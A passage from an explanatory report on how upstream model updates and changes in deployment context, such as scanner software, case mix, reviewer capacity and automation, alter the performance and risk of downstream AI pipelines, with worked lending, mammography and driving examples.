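NFR(v, v′) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number or zero. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) credits this formulation to Xie and colleagues, who then replaced the strict limit with a training method that is easier to carry out. The new model learns both from correct answers and from the old model's outputs, a technique known as distillation. Other researchers combine several models, or keep the old version running and choose between the two answers case by case. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) deals with models that developers retrain after collecting more data. Ordinary retraining gave high negative flip rates, so the method mixes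 the parameters of the old and new models.

Image search needs a different kind of compatibility, between a new model's output and the data the old model stored. A search system stores a numerical description of every picture and compares each query's description with the stored ones. After an upgrade, the new model describes the queries, but reprocessing the stored pictures takes time, so for a while the store holds both old and new descriptions. *Hot-Refresh Model Upgrades with Regression-Alleviating Compatible Training in Image Retrieval* (2022) found that accuracy could be lower with 20 percent of the descriptions updated than with none, even though the new descriptions were better. One reason is that the new model's description of a wrong picture can be closer to the query than the old model's description of the right one.

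These methods help the lender only if the vendor uses them, and a vendor measures flips on its own task. A new forgery model might have no negative flips at the vendor's threshold of 0.5 and still miss many more forgeries at the lender's 0.8.

A downstream company could instead try to predict which cases the updated model will get wrong that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested this on five updates of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's confidence was the most useful signal for multiple-choice questions and simpler arithmetic. For harder mathematics and programming, the difference between the two versions' ratings of the same text was more often useful. No signal was best for every update. The paper also sketches a system that sends the riskiest cases back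 to the old model. Some of the samples were small, with only 10 to 17 such errors per update on one of the two programming tests. The method also needs access to the internals of both models, which companies that sell models as an online service do not usually give.

### What happens when language models change

The best-known study of such a change, by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's answers to programming problems that ran directly as code fell from 52 to 10 percent. Much of the drop came from the June version's tendency to put markers around its code, which make it display neatly in a chat window. A person would copy only the code, but a program that tried to run the whole answer would get an error. The result is therefore good evidence that the update could break a chain, but not that GPT-4 had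 become worse at programming.

Other tests in the study drew justified criticism. One tested whether the model could identify prime numbers, but at first it included only primes. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that the March version nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always no. Accuracy therefore fell from 98 to 2 percent, although neither version seemed able to tell primes from other numbers. When Chen and colleagues added numbers that were not prime, accuracy fell less, from 84 to 51 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly objected that readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. That distinction matters less for a downstream component, which depends on how the upstream model behaves.

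A provider can change a model, its safety rules or the servers that run it while customers keep using the same address, as *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) correctly states. However, the paper misleadingly describes the fall in code that ran as happening without a version change. The study that measured the fall compared two dated versions.

In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) compared three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 900 questions, changing only the model name in their requests. They asked each model every question 50 times, because language models can answer the same question differently each time and a single wrong answer after an update may be chance. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if the share of correct answers changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

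| Update | Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
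| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every update reliably improved performance on some questions and reliably worsened it on others in every test, as did moving directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol. Chance does not plausibly explain these changes, because when Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels a thousand times and repeated the analysis, they almost never found a reliable change.

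They also show why a quick check before an update can mislead. They drew one answer at random for each question and model, as many companies would when testing a new version. Across all the comparisons, 175 answers went from right to wrong, but only 87 of those were on questions where the model had reliably got worse. The check missed another 115 reliable regressions. J.-P. Cacioli had found a similar problem with smaller open-weight models, where single answers missed 42 percent of the questions on which results had reliably changed.

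The drop in instruction-following was again mostly due to formatting. Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under strict marking, but the difference was 0.04 points when the marking program ignored superficial layout details. The same update could therefore considerably degrade one customer's system and barely affect another's, depending on how strictly each system parses the answers.

Changes in length were also hard to see in the averages. On the instruction questions, the median exchange was 13 percent longer with Sol than with GPT-5.5, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that these models process. The 95th percentile, the length that only one exchange in twenty exceeds, was 68 percent higher. A downstream component with a limit on length or time could start to fail on the longest exchanges even if the answers were good.

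The percentages in the table probably overstate what an ordinary user would see. Xu and Wu chose tests on which the models were right on some attempts and wrong on others, and rejected several well-known tests because the models nearly always gave the same result. They also tested models from only one company and did not connect them to any downstream system.

Reports from working applications are less precise. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how an application called Tursio failed over successive GPT versions, and how its developers rewrote its instructions and built tests for later moves. Many developers seem not to prepare in this way. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications that used language models the provider had since withdrawn. Four in five moves to a replacement came after the old model had become unavailable, and the share was higher when the provider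 had given less notice. Because providers withdraw old models, even a developer who stays on a fixed version can only postpone the update.

### New software on mammography machines

Breast screening in north-east Scotland provides unusually direct evidence that a frozen model's performance can degrade. Researchers ran Mia, a commercial AI system, on 55,916 stored screening examinations from 2016 to 2019. Mia scores each examination and recommends recalling the woman for more tests if the score is above a threshold. It ranked the examinations well, with a 95 percent chance of scoring a woman with cancer above one without. But at the threshold the vendor had set beforehand, it would have recalled 47.7 percent of the women, compared with the 5 percent recalled by the screening service.

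The vendor used some of the local examinations to set a higher threshold, which revealed that the monthly recall rate had suddenly risen on four of the five machines, at different times. The image files showed that each jump followed an update to the machine's own software, from version 1.7 to 1.8. Mia, which nobody had changed, would have recalled between 8.3 and 13.2 percent of women each month before the updates and between 23.8 and 38.6 percent afterwards.

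The staggered dates make other explanations unlikely. A change in which women attended would not have made the rate jump one machine at a time. The new images did not cause problems for the radiologists who read them first. Their monthly recall rate was between 3.8 and 6.9 percent before the updates and between 2.5 and 7.9 percent after them, and they found about the same share of cancers. A hospital that relied on its radiologists' opinion of the new software would therefore have had no reason for concern.

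As with the lender's forgery score, the scale of the scores had changed, but here the scores went up and the extra errors were false alarms. The vendor had to set separate thresholds of about 0.27 for the old software and 0.43 for the new. With these thresholds, in the examinations not used to set them, Mia would have found 277 of 303 cancers and recalled 13 percent of the women. The first radiologist had found 261 and recalled 5.4 percent.

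The study covered one product and one region, and the researchers could not tell which of several changes to the machine software was responsible. Because they used stored images, the false alarms affected no patients. But hospitals do update such machines. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* collected data on 498 systems, most of those in the UK's breast screening programme, and found many different software versions and image settings, which also changed over time. It did not test any AI on the images. Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, suggests that hospitals ask an AI supplier whether it rechecks performance when image processing changes.

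Other screening systems have had milder problems or none. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers connected Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, they found a distribution shift and had to adjust the threshold. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports steady results for one AI system on three makes of scanner in the UK. The system found 76.9 to 79.9 percent of cancers and correctly cleared 89.2 to 89.9 percent of healthy women.

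### When a better upstream model helps

Upstream improvements often help. The lender's original credit model makes far more mistakes when it receives an incorrect income. If a new document model misreads 5 percent of payslips instead of 10, the credit model's overall error rate falls from 6.6 to 5.3 percent without retraining.

This case differs from the correction cascade because the credit model was trained on different data. Here it was trained on incomes typed by clerks, nearly all of them correct, so a more accurate document model brings its inputs closer to the training data. In the cascade, the credit model was trained on readings that were 5 percent too low, so the same kind of improvement moved its inputs further from the training data. A lender that knows which data its downstream model was trained and tested on can often predict whether an upstream improvement will move the inputs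 closer to that data or further from it.

Medical imaging again offers some evidence. *Application of a pulmonary nodule detection program using AI technology* reports that a program for detecting nodules (small growths) in the lungs worked better on scans reconstructed by deep learning than by older methods, even at the lowest radiation dose. The program still had difficulty with small nodules.

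Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues (2026) studied a chain of two AI models more closely in *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness*. They added realistic noise to X-rays and brain scans, used three kinds of AI model to restore the images, and passed the results to diagnostic models trained on the original images. With more noise, a standard measure of image quality fell by 26 percent for the brain scans and 9 percent for the X-rays, but the accuracy of the diagnostic models changed by only about 3 percent and 1 percent. The restored images evidently kept most of the information needed for diagnosis.

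The average was stable, but some gaps between groups changed. For the X-rays, Wohlrapp and colleagues examined 12 findings with each of the three restoration models, or 36 combinations. The gap in error rates between men and women grew significantly in eight combinations and shrank significantly in none. Differences between age groups narrowed more often than they widened. Most of the changes were modest compared with the existing gaps, but some were about five percentage points.

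A frozen model can tolerate only limited change in its inputs. *A Diagnostic Gap Framework for Evaluating Reconstruction Fidelity in Weakly Supervised Mammography* (2026) passed reconstructed breast images to a diagnostic model. The model's decisions held up when the reconstructions closely resembled the originals but broke down when they differed a lot. How good an image looks to a person is a poor guide to whether a model will still work on it. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses a study in which AI-reconstructed scans were rated higher for quality than conventional ones but were worse for detecting cancer that had spread to the liver. The AI scans also used less radiation, so the study can't show how much of the loss was due to the AI.

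The effect of an update also depends on the downstream model. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* reports an ultrasound study that trained several models to recognise breast cancer from measurements of tissue stiffness, using 1,288 cases recorded with one version of the imaging software. The study then tested the models, without retraining them, on 385 other cases with both the original and the updated software. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, one model improved from 0.872 to 0.934 with the update and another from 0.902 to 0.941. A third fell from 0.894 to 0.847, although that fall was only just statistically significant. All three had learned from the same cases and received the same update, so the maker of the imaging software could not have predicted the effect on a customer's model without testing that model.

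## When an upstream improvement leaves a retrained system worse

A company that notices an upstream update can retrain its downstream model on the new outputs. Retraining fixes many faults of a frozen system, such as a threshold chosen for the old scores, but it does not fix a self-defeating improvement, which Wu and colleagues define in *Fixes That Fail*.

Suppose v′ replaces v, and the company retrains the downstream model w with the same learning algorithm to produce w′. The update is self-defeating if, for at least one downstream model,

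ℓ_v(v′) < ℓ_v(v) and ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w),

where each ℓ is a model's loss on its own fixed test set. The new upstream model is better at its own task, but the retrained downstream model is worse at its task than the old one was. One harmed downstream model is enough, even if the update helps every other customer.

### Where the harm can come from

Wu and colleagues start from the gap between the chain's risk and the lowest risk that any model could achieve on the final task. They split this gap into three parts. If R(w∘v) is the risk of w when it works on the outputs of v, then

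R(w∘v) − R(w\*) = [R(w†∘v) − R(w\*)] + [R(w_H∘v) − R(w†∘v)] + [R(w∘v) − R(w_H∘v)].

Here w\* is the best possible model for the final task, and w† is the best possible model that works from v's outputs. The company normally considers only one type of model, such as those that separate two classes with a straight line, and w_H is the best of that type. w is the model that training produces. From left to right, the bracketed terms are the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. If an update makes the retrained chain worse, at least one of these errors must have grown.

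An invented example shows how each one grows. Out of 100 loan applicants, 10 earn 1,000 a month and will default. Another 65 earn 3,000 and 20 earn 6,000, and all of them will repay. The other 5 are forgers who claim to earn 12,000 and will not repay. The old document model drops a digit from five-figure incomes, so it reads 12,000 as 1,200. The credit model receives only the income figure and declines anyone below a single cut-off. With the cut-off at 2,000, it declines the low earners and, by luck, the forgers, so it makes no mistakes.

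A retrained system can get worse after an upstream improvement if the new outputs lack something the downstream model needs. Say the vendor's new version reads every income above 6,000 as 6,000. This is more accurate, because the forgers' incomes are now wrong by 6,000 instead of 10,800. But the forgers now look exactly like the 20 honest high earners, so the best any credit model can do is approve all 25 and get 5 wrong. Wu and colleagues give the example of an image model that distinguishes cats from dogs. An update could improve it by giving all dogs almost the same description, which would ruin a downstream model that identifies breeds.

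If the new version instead reads 12,000 correctly, the credit model has all the information it needs. A second cut-off above 6,000 would let it decline the forgers, but the lender's type of model has only one, so it will approve them. This is approximation error, and no amount of training data will fix it. In Wu and colleagues' own illustration, the upstream model predicts points on a plane. The new points are closer to the truth, but a straight line no longer separates the two classes.

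Suppose the credit model can now have two cut-offs, and the lender retrains it on 20 past applications. The chance that none of the 20 came from a forger is 36 percent, and the model then has no data from which to learn the upper cut-off. Before the update, low earners and forgers both had low readings, and the chance of a sample with neither was only 4 percent. The new chain needs more data to learn the right rule, so its estimation error grows.

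In all three cases the lender can end up with the same five bad loans, so it cannot identify the cause from the final error rate. More data would fix the estimation error and a more flexible model would fix the approximation error, but only the vendor can restore information that its model has removed.

### When two upstream errors had cancelled out

A downstream model often has more than one upstream model. Wu and colleagues then split the upstream error again. For upstream models u and v, the new term is

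R(w†∘(u, v)) − R(w†∘(u, v_u)),

where v_u is the best possible partner for u, and w† is the best downstream model for whichever pair it receives. They call this the upstream compatibility error. It measures the cost of pairing u with v instead of with its ideal partner. An update to u can change which partner would be ideal, and so leave v badly matched although nobody has touched it.

Suppose one model reads an applicant's base pay, another reads any extras, and the credit model uses the total. The applicant has base pay of 2,500, a shift allowance of 400 and a bonus of 100. The base-pay model wrongly includes the allowance and the extras model wrongly leaves it out, so their outputs of 2,900 and 100 add up to the correct 3,000. The vendor then corrects the base-pay model, and the total falls to 2,600. Retraining the credit model would solve the problem if every applicant had the same allowance,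 but allowances vary and neither upstream model includes them any more.

An update can also make two models too similar. Suppose a lender uses two models to detect forgeries and refers any application that either one flags. One catches 80 percent of forgeries and the other 90 percent. If they fail independently, together they miss 2 percent. The lender then replaces the weaker model with one that catches exactly the same forgeries as the stronger one. The replacement is better alone than the model it replaced, but the pair now misses 10 percent.

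Wu and colleagues demonstrate both effects only with simple drawings. They argue that similar cases could arise in advertising, where one model predicts whether a person will click on an ad and another predicts whether they will buy the product. Nobody can buy without clicking first, so the two models' predictions are likely to be related.

### The experiment with driving images

The main experiment used a system that a self-driving car might have. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the same scene, and an upstream model estimates the disparity of each pixel, which is how far a point shifts sideways between the two pictures. A fixed formula converts the disparities into distances and then into a three-dimensional cloud of points, called pseudo-LiDAR because it imitates the output of a lidar. Downstream models then detect cars and pedestrians in the cloud. The pictures came from KITTI, a public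 collection of driving data.

Wu and colleagues trained two versions of the upstream model. The old version minimised the average error in distance, and the new one minimised the average error in disparity. They judged both by disparity error, which fell from 1.28 to 1.21.

Training on distance penalises errors about distant objects more heavily than training on disparity does, because distance equals a constant divided by disparity. With a constant of 400 (an invented figure), a point 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and a point 40 metres away has a disparity of 10. If the model estimates both disparities one unit too low, it places the near point 26 centimetres too far away and the distant one 4.4 metres too far. Training on disparity penalises these two errors equally.

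The researchers retrained two kinds of detector, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet, for each version of the upstream model. The table gives the detectors' average precision in three dimensions, a score from 0 to 100 that rises as a detector finds more objects and falls as it raises more false alarms. The last column gives their scores with the true distances.

| Task | Detector | Old upstream model | New upstream model | True distances |
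|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell, while Frustum PointNet's score for pedestrians barely changed. When the researchers scored positions as seen from above, ignoring height, all four fell, with Frustum PointNet's pedestrian score dropping from 50.49 to 48.29.

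For cars, Wu and colleagues blame the upstream error. The new upstream model's disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Most cars in the data were fairly far away, so the model had improved mainly on points that mattered less to the car detector.

This cannot explain the result for pedestrians, because the test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model's distance estimates were better. But the detectors had also trained on people farther away, whose shapes the new model made noisier. Wu and colleagues suspected that these examples interfered with learning what a pedestrian looks like, so they removed the distant pedestrians from the training data and retrained the detectors. Both then scored higher with the new upstream model than with the old one. Point-RCNN rose from 30.53 to 34.20, and Frustum PointNet rose from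 44.10 to 46.14.

With the old upstream model, the distant examples helped Point-RCNN, which lost almost four points without them, but with the new one they hurt it. This reversal supports their explanation, though it can't separate approximation error from estimation error. After the fix, Point-RCNN scored 34.20, still slightly below its original 34.42. Only Frustum PointNet ended up clearly ahead of its original score.

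The evidence comes from only one dataset and from models that are now old. The losses for cars are only about one point, and the paper gives a single score for each combination without a margin of error, so chance may account for part of the losses. The upgrade is somewhat artificial, because the new model scored better on disparity after the researchers trained it for disparity, and the old one would probably have scored better on distance. A vendor that added more training data might have improved both scores. The experiment shows that self-defeating improvements can happen in a realistic system, but not how often they do.

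### Later evidence

Nobody seems to have repeated the driving experiment directly. The best later evidence comes from image generators, many of which are chains of separately trained models. An autoencoder learns to compress pictures into short codes and restore pictures from them. A second model, often a diffusion model, then learns to produce new codes, which the autoencoder turns into new pictures. Developers normally judge an autoencoder by how faithfully it restores the originals.

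Xu, He and colleagues (2026) trained new diffusion models for each of 13 public autoencoders in *Making Reconstruction FID Predictive of Diffusion Generation FID*. The more faithfully an autoencoder restored pictures pixel by pixel, the worse the generated pictures tended to be, with a correlation of about −0.8 between the two kinds of quality. Every diffusion model had been trained on the codes of its own autoencoder, so a lack of retraining cannot explain this.

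Xu and colleagues suggest that faithful restoration favours codes that lie far apart, since this makes pictures easier for the autoencoder to tell apart. But a diffusion model often produces codes that lie between those it learned from, and if the gaps are wide, these codes produce nonsense when restored. The researchers tested this by averaging each code with its nearest neighbour and restoring a picture from the result. The quality of these pictures correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.92) with the quality of the generated ones. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the harm is mostly a downstream error, because a more faithful code retains more information but is harder to learn from.

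The 13 autoencoders differ in many ways and are not successive versions of one product. *Denoising Vision Transformer Autoencoder with Spectral Self-Regularization* (2025) compares versions of one design with different code sizes, which is closer to a real update. Larger codes consistently improved restoration and worsened generation. *Rethinking the Objectives of Vector-Quantized Tokenizers for Image Synthesis* (2022) had found that strengthening a similar component improved restoration, but the original version generated the best pictures.

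Results from driving are more mixed, and they come from studies that did not retrain the planner, the software that plans a car's path. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) connected planners to models that predict the movements of other road users. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and some models with up to 86 percent fewer parameters matched or outperformed the full versions. In contrast, *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) found that improving three object detectors raised the share of successful drives in five of six combinations of detector and planner. Both studies support testing the connected system, but neither shows whether retraining would have helped.

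Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, studied a chain of four language-model components that handled requests from shoppers. The router, which chooses the next tool to use, caused the most failures. Yoon and Kim added five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's instructions, and overall performance fell in two of three versions of the chain, each built on a different model. Similar examples worked better when given to the component that rewrites the shopper's request. Yoon and Kim suggest that later components had adapted to the router's usual errors and no longer suited its output once those errors were corrected.

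The paper's data give a reason to doubt that the later components had come to depend on the router's errors. If they had, correct choices should have harmed performance too. Instead, replacing the router's choices with correct ones greatly improved performance in both versions where this was tried, including one that the added examples had harmed. A simpler possibility is that the examples made the router worse. In the version they harmed most, the examples came from another model's mistakes.

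### Does training the whole chain together solve it?

If separate goals cause the trouble, an obvious remedy is to train the whole chain together. Qian, Garg and colleagues (2020) had already done this in *End-to-End Pseudo-LiDAR for Image-Based 3D Object Detection*, with a chain much like the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment. They noted that only about 10 percent of the pixels in KITTI belong to cars, pedestrians and cyclists, while a distance model normally gives every pixel equal weight. They made the conversion from distances to points mathematically smooth where necessary, so that they could use detection errors to adjust the distance model as well.

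On objects of moderate difficulty, average precision rose from 50.1 to 51.7 for cars and from 21.3 to 24.9 for pedestrians. The average distance error hardly changed, falling from 1.000 to 0.984 at 10 to 20 metres, for example. The gain seems to have come from placing errors where they did less damage, a change that would barely show up in a vendor's own test. With a real lidar, the same car detector scored 78.9, so joint training closed only about 6 percent of the gap.

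Qian and colleagues did not train for detection alone. Their training goal was

L = λ_det L_det + λ_depth L_depth,

which combines detection error with distance error, each with its own weight λ. They warned that without the distance term, the two models could settle on an arbitrary private code that worked on the training pictures and much worse on new ones.

Image generators can fail more severely. The second model is trained to predict the autoencoder's codes. If the autoencoder is also trained to reduce the prediction error, the easiest way to do so is to give every picture almost the same code, which is very easy to predict but carries almost no information. *Diffusion As Self-Distillation* (2025) traces this collapse to a term in the training error that grows with the spread of the codes, so reducing the error pushes the codes together. *SpeeDiff* (2026) reports the same failure, and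 *How to Train Your Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) describes measures to prevent it in a model that writes text.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenFirst*, tested how much difference such measures make. With one type of generator, separate training scored 36.33 on a scale where lower scores mean more realistic pictures. Simple joint training was far worse, at 294.90, but joint training with a correction that keeps the codes spread out was far better, at 5.10. However, with this best version, the error in restoring existing pictures rose from 0.53 to 1.26.

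Generation and restoration still conflicted after Zheng and colleagues had prevented the collapse. As they gave generation more weight, its score improved from 120.60 to 8.06, but the restoration error rose from 0.53 to 4.20. Larger models did not remove the conflict, but training mainly for generation at first and giving restoration more weight later produced a better compromise. Wu and colleagues had likewise cautioned that joint training cannot satisfy every downstream task if the tasks have conflicting requirements, as detecting distant cars and detecting nearby pedestrians may.

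Joint training therefore removes one cause of self-defeating improvements, the upstream model's separate goal, but only while developers keep training the whole chain together. If a vendor later replaces one component with a version it trained separately, the problem can return. Most methods still rely on an autoencoder that developers train separately and then freeze, according to *LDM-is-AE* (2026), although *Lens* (2026) describes a shift towards autoencoders that suit the generator.

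Zheng and colleagues also found that combining joint and separate training can work better than either alone. With a diffusion model as the generator, separate training scored 7.90, and their corrected joint training did much worse, at 92.38. When they froze the jointly trained autoencoder and trained a new diffusion model on its codes, the score improved to 3.57. A supplier could develop a component this way, alongside a typical downstream model, and then sell it as a fixed part, although customers with other tasks might gain nothing.

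Like decision trees, many parts of a chain of language models, databases and ordinary code block the error signals that joint training needs, as the survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) explains. *Optimas* (2025) proposes learning a separate score for each component, designed to rise when the whole system's result improves. Developers can then improve components one at a time without the expense of running the whole system for every change. The method addresses the mismatch between local and final goals, but it can prevent self-defeating improvements only as long as the learned scores continue to match the final result.

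## How risk changes when every component stays the same

A chain can become more dangerous even if nobody updates any of its parts. Its risk depends on its components, the connections between them, the cases it receives, the actions its outputs trigger, and the checks between an output and an action. Component tests cover only the components, so a tester has to make assumptions about everything else, and those assumptions can become false at any time after the test.

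The lender, for example, could change its risk profile by advertising to new customers, letting another department use the forgery score, paying out loans without a signature, or growing faster than its review team. None of these changes would appear in a log of model versions. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) makes the same point about laws that sort AI systems into risk classes. A "low-risk" system can become high-risk without any technical change because companies start to use it differently. Paz offers no data, but simple arithmetic shows that this can happen.

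### New connections and new uses

Suppose the lender's document model wrongly gives 4 percent of genuine payslips a forgery score above 0.8. (The lender's numbers are again invented.) At first, a high score only sends the application to a reviewer, which delays an honest applicant by a day. Then the fraud department starts using the same scores to freeze the account of any existing customer whose payslip scores above 0.8. If 5,000 honest customers upload a payslip that year, 200 of them lose access to their money. The model's error rate is the same as before, but its errors now do far more harm.

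Companies can be tempted to treat evidence from an old use as evidence for a new one. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a subsystem that Boeing added to its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for using it in the airliner. But the subsystem differed in important ways in the airliner, Boeing did not tell pilots about the differences, and two fatal crashes followed.

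A new connection can also give two components an ability that neither had alone. Say one of the lender's AI assistants can look up customers' security answers but can't change anything, and another can reset the password of anyone who supplies the right answers. Once somebody connects them, they can take over any account. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves the general point with a minimal example, in which two agents can reach a forbidden capability only by combining the ones they already have. A diagram that shows only how each single ability leads to another would miss the danger, because neither ability is enough by itself.

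The proof shows that safe components can form an unsafe system, but it does not show how often this happens. The paper also claims that better component design cannot fix the problem. That claim is too strong, because the lender could remove one ability from one assistant, although only someone who had examined both assistants would know to do so.

### A different mix of cases

A component's overall error rate is the sum of π_g × R_g over all groups, where R_g is its error rate on group g and π_g is that group's share of the cases. Suppose the credit model is wrong about 2 percent of applicants with a salary and 12 percent of those with irregular earnings. When one applicant in ten has irregular earnings, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12 = 3 percent. If an advertising campaign raises their share to four in ten, the overall error rate rises to 6 percent, even though the model's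 error rate for each group has not changed.

The kind of harm can change too. If most errors about salaried applicants are loans that go bad, and most errors about people with irregular earnings are refusals of people who would have repaid, the campaign shifts much of the harm from the lender to its applicants. Errors about people with irregular earnings rise from 40 percent of all errors before the campaign to 80 percent afterwards.

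Reusing a component in another system can expose it to cases that its designers never considered. The Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence in 1996, used guidance software from Ariane 4. Leveson explains in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that the software received an unexpected input value and shut down its computer, as its designers had intended. They had assumed that only random hardware faults would cause such a shutdown, and that a backup could then take over. But the backup received the same value and shut down too, an extreme case of correlated errors.

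### More work than the reviewers can handle

Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a day and refers 5 percent, or 500, to its reviewers, who can handle exactly 500. Applications then rise to 16,000 a day. The document model still refers 5 percent, which is now 800. The software treats any referral still unopened at the end of the day as genuine, so 300 a day pass without review.

The table shows what happens to forgeries if 1 percent of applications are forged, the document model refers 90 percent of forgeries, and reviewers pick files at random and recognise every forgery they open.

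| Per day | 10,000 applications | 16,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| Referrals | 500 | 800 |
| Referrals reviewed | 500 | 500 |
| Referrals passed by default | 0 | 300 |
| Forgeries received | 100 | 160 |
| Forgeries referred | 90 | 144 |
| Forgeries stopped | 90 | 90 |
| Forgeries that get through | 10 | 70 |

Applications rose by 60 percent, but the number of forgeries that get through rose sevenfold. The document model still catches 90 percent of forgeries in any test, while the chain now stops only 56 percent.

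For N applications a day, the number of referrals that pass unreviewed is

max(0, 0.05N − 500).

The number of unreviewed referrals therefore does not rise until applications exceed 10,000 a day, after which every further thousand adds 50. Averages can hide this increase. If the lender alternates between 8,000 and 12,000 applications a day, the average of 10,000 matches its review capacity, but 100 referrals go unreviewed on each busy day.

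Any other default would also do some harm. If the software declined unopened referrals, it would stop the extra forgeries but also refuse about 246 honest applicants a day. If it held them in a queue, 3,000 people would be waiting after ten days. If the reviewers worked faster, they would spend less than four minutes on a file instead of six and would probably miss more forgeries. Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem, but someone would first have to compare the number of referrals on busy days with the number the team can handle, and no model's test includes either figure.

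### More authority to act without review

Overload lets the software make decisions that people used to make. Companies also give software such authority on purpose, for example by dropping the signature that a loan used to need. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose a Bayesian framework, meaning one built from conditional probabilities, for the effect of this choice:

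E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H].

P(F) is the probability that the system fails on a decision. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. Model tests mainly measure P(F). Removing a signature raises the probability that a failure leads to harm, and using the score to freeze accounts raises the severity.

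Srivastava and Sah illustrate the formula with an invented lender that handles 1,000 applications a month. The system fails on 3 percent of them, and each harmful failure costs 50,000 dollars. With almost full automation, 85 percent of failures cause harm, so the lender expects 25.5 harmful failures and a loss of 1,275,000 dollars a month. With human review, 15 percent cause harm, and the expected loss falls to 225,000 dollars. Review would be worth paying for even if it cost 100,000 dollars a month.

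In this scheme, A is the highest of three ratings: how much the system decides by itself, how hard it is for people to override it, and how slowly they detect failures. Because the overloaded review team leaves files unopened, it detects failures more slowly, and A rises even though nobody has changed a setting.

There is very little evidence for the framework. The formula follows from its assumptions, but the numbers for the lender are made up. The only real case is Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost 440 million dollars in 45 minutes in 2012 after new software reactivated old code. Srivastava and Sah assume that the firm could have lost at most 500 million dollars and that a failure had a 90 percent chance of causing harm. They then work backwards from the loss to a failure probability of about 98 percent.

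A single loss can't support that calculation, because the formula gives an average over all possible outcomes and the 440 million dollars was only one of them. The loss that day would have been the same even if the failure had been a one-in-a-hundred accident. The case also gives little support to their view that Knight should have put more into oversight and less into accuracy. By their estimates, better testing would have cut the expected loss by 90 percent and more oversight would have cut it by 83 percent. They leave a proper test to future research and think it would need more than 500 recorded incidents.

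Both main assumptions are also open to doubt. The first is that the probability of failure does not depend on the level of automation. Srivastava and Sah concede that this may be false for Knight, where heavy automation may have discouraged careful testing. The second is that harm occurs only after a failure, which excludes every case where all the parts do what their developers intended and the result is still bad.

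### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Fairness research has precise examples of such cases. Suppose an employer uses one model to select résumés and another to score interviews, and 1,000 people from each of two groups apply. The résumé model passes 800 people from group A and 680 from group B, so group B's pass rate is 85 percent of group A's. The interview model then passes 400 of the 800 and 289 of the 680, and the ratio is again 85 percent. A common American rule of thumb treats a ratio below 80 percent as a warning sign of discrimination. Each model meets that standard, but the chain doesn't, because group B's overall pass rate is about 72 percent of group A's.

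*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) shows when ratios multiply in this way. It compares the groups' chances at each stage, looking only at people who are qualified for the job. The interview ratio has to come from people who passed the résumé stage, so a figure from another pool of candidates may not apply. The résumé ratio has to come from people who are qualified for the job, which is harder because a résumé model may judge something other than that qualification.

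Suppose 100 people in each group could do the job, but 90 in group A have a well-written résumé and only 60 in group B do, because fewer people in group B had advice on writing one. The résumé model passes everyone with a good résumé, and the interview model passes everyone who can do the job. Each model applies the same standard to both groups, but the employer still ends up with 90 people from group A and only 67 percent as many, 60, from group B.

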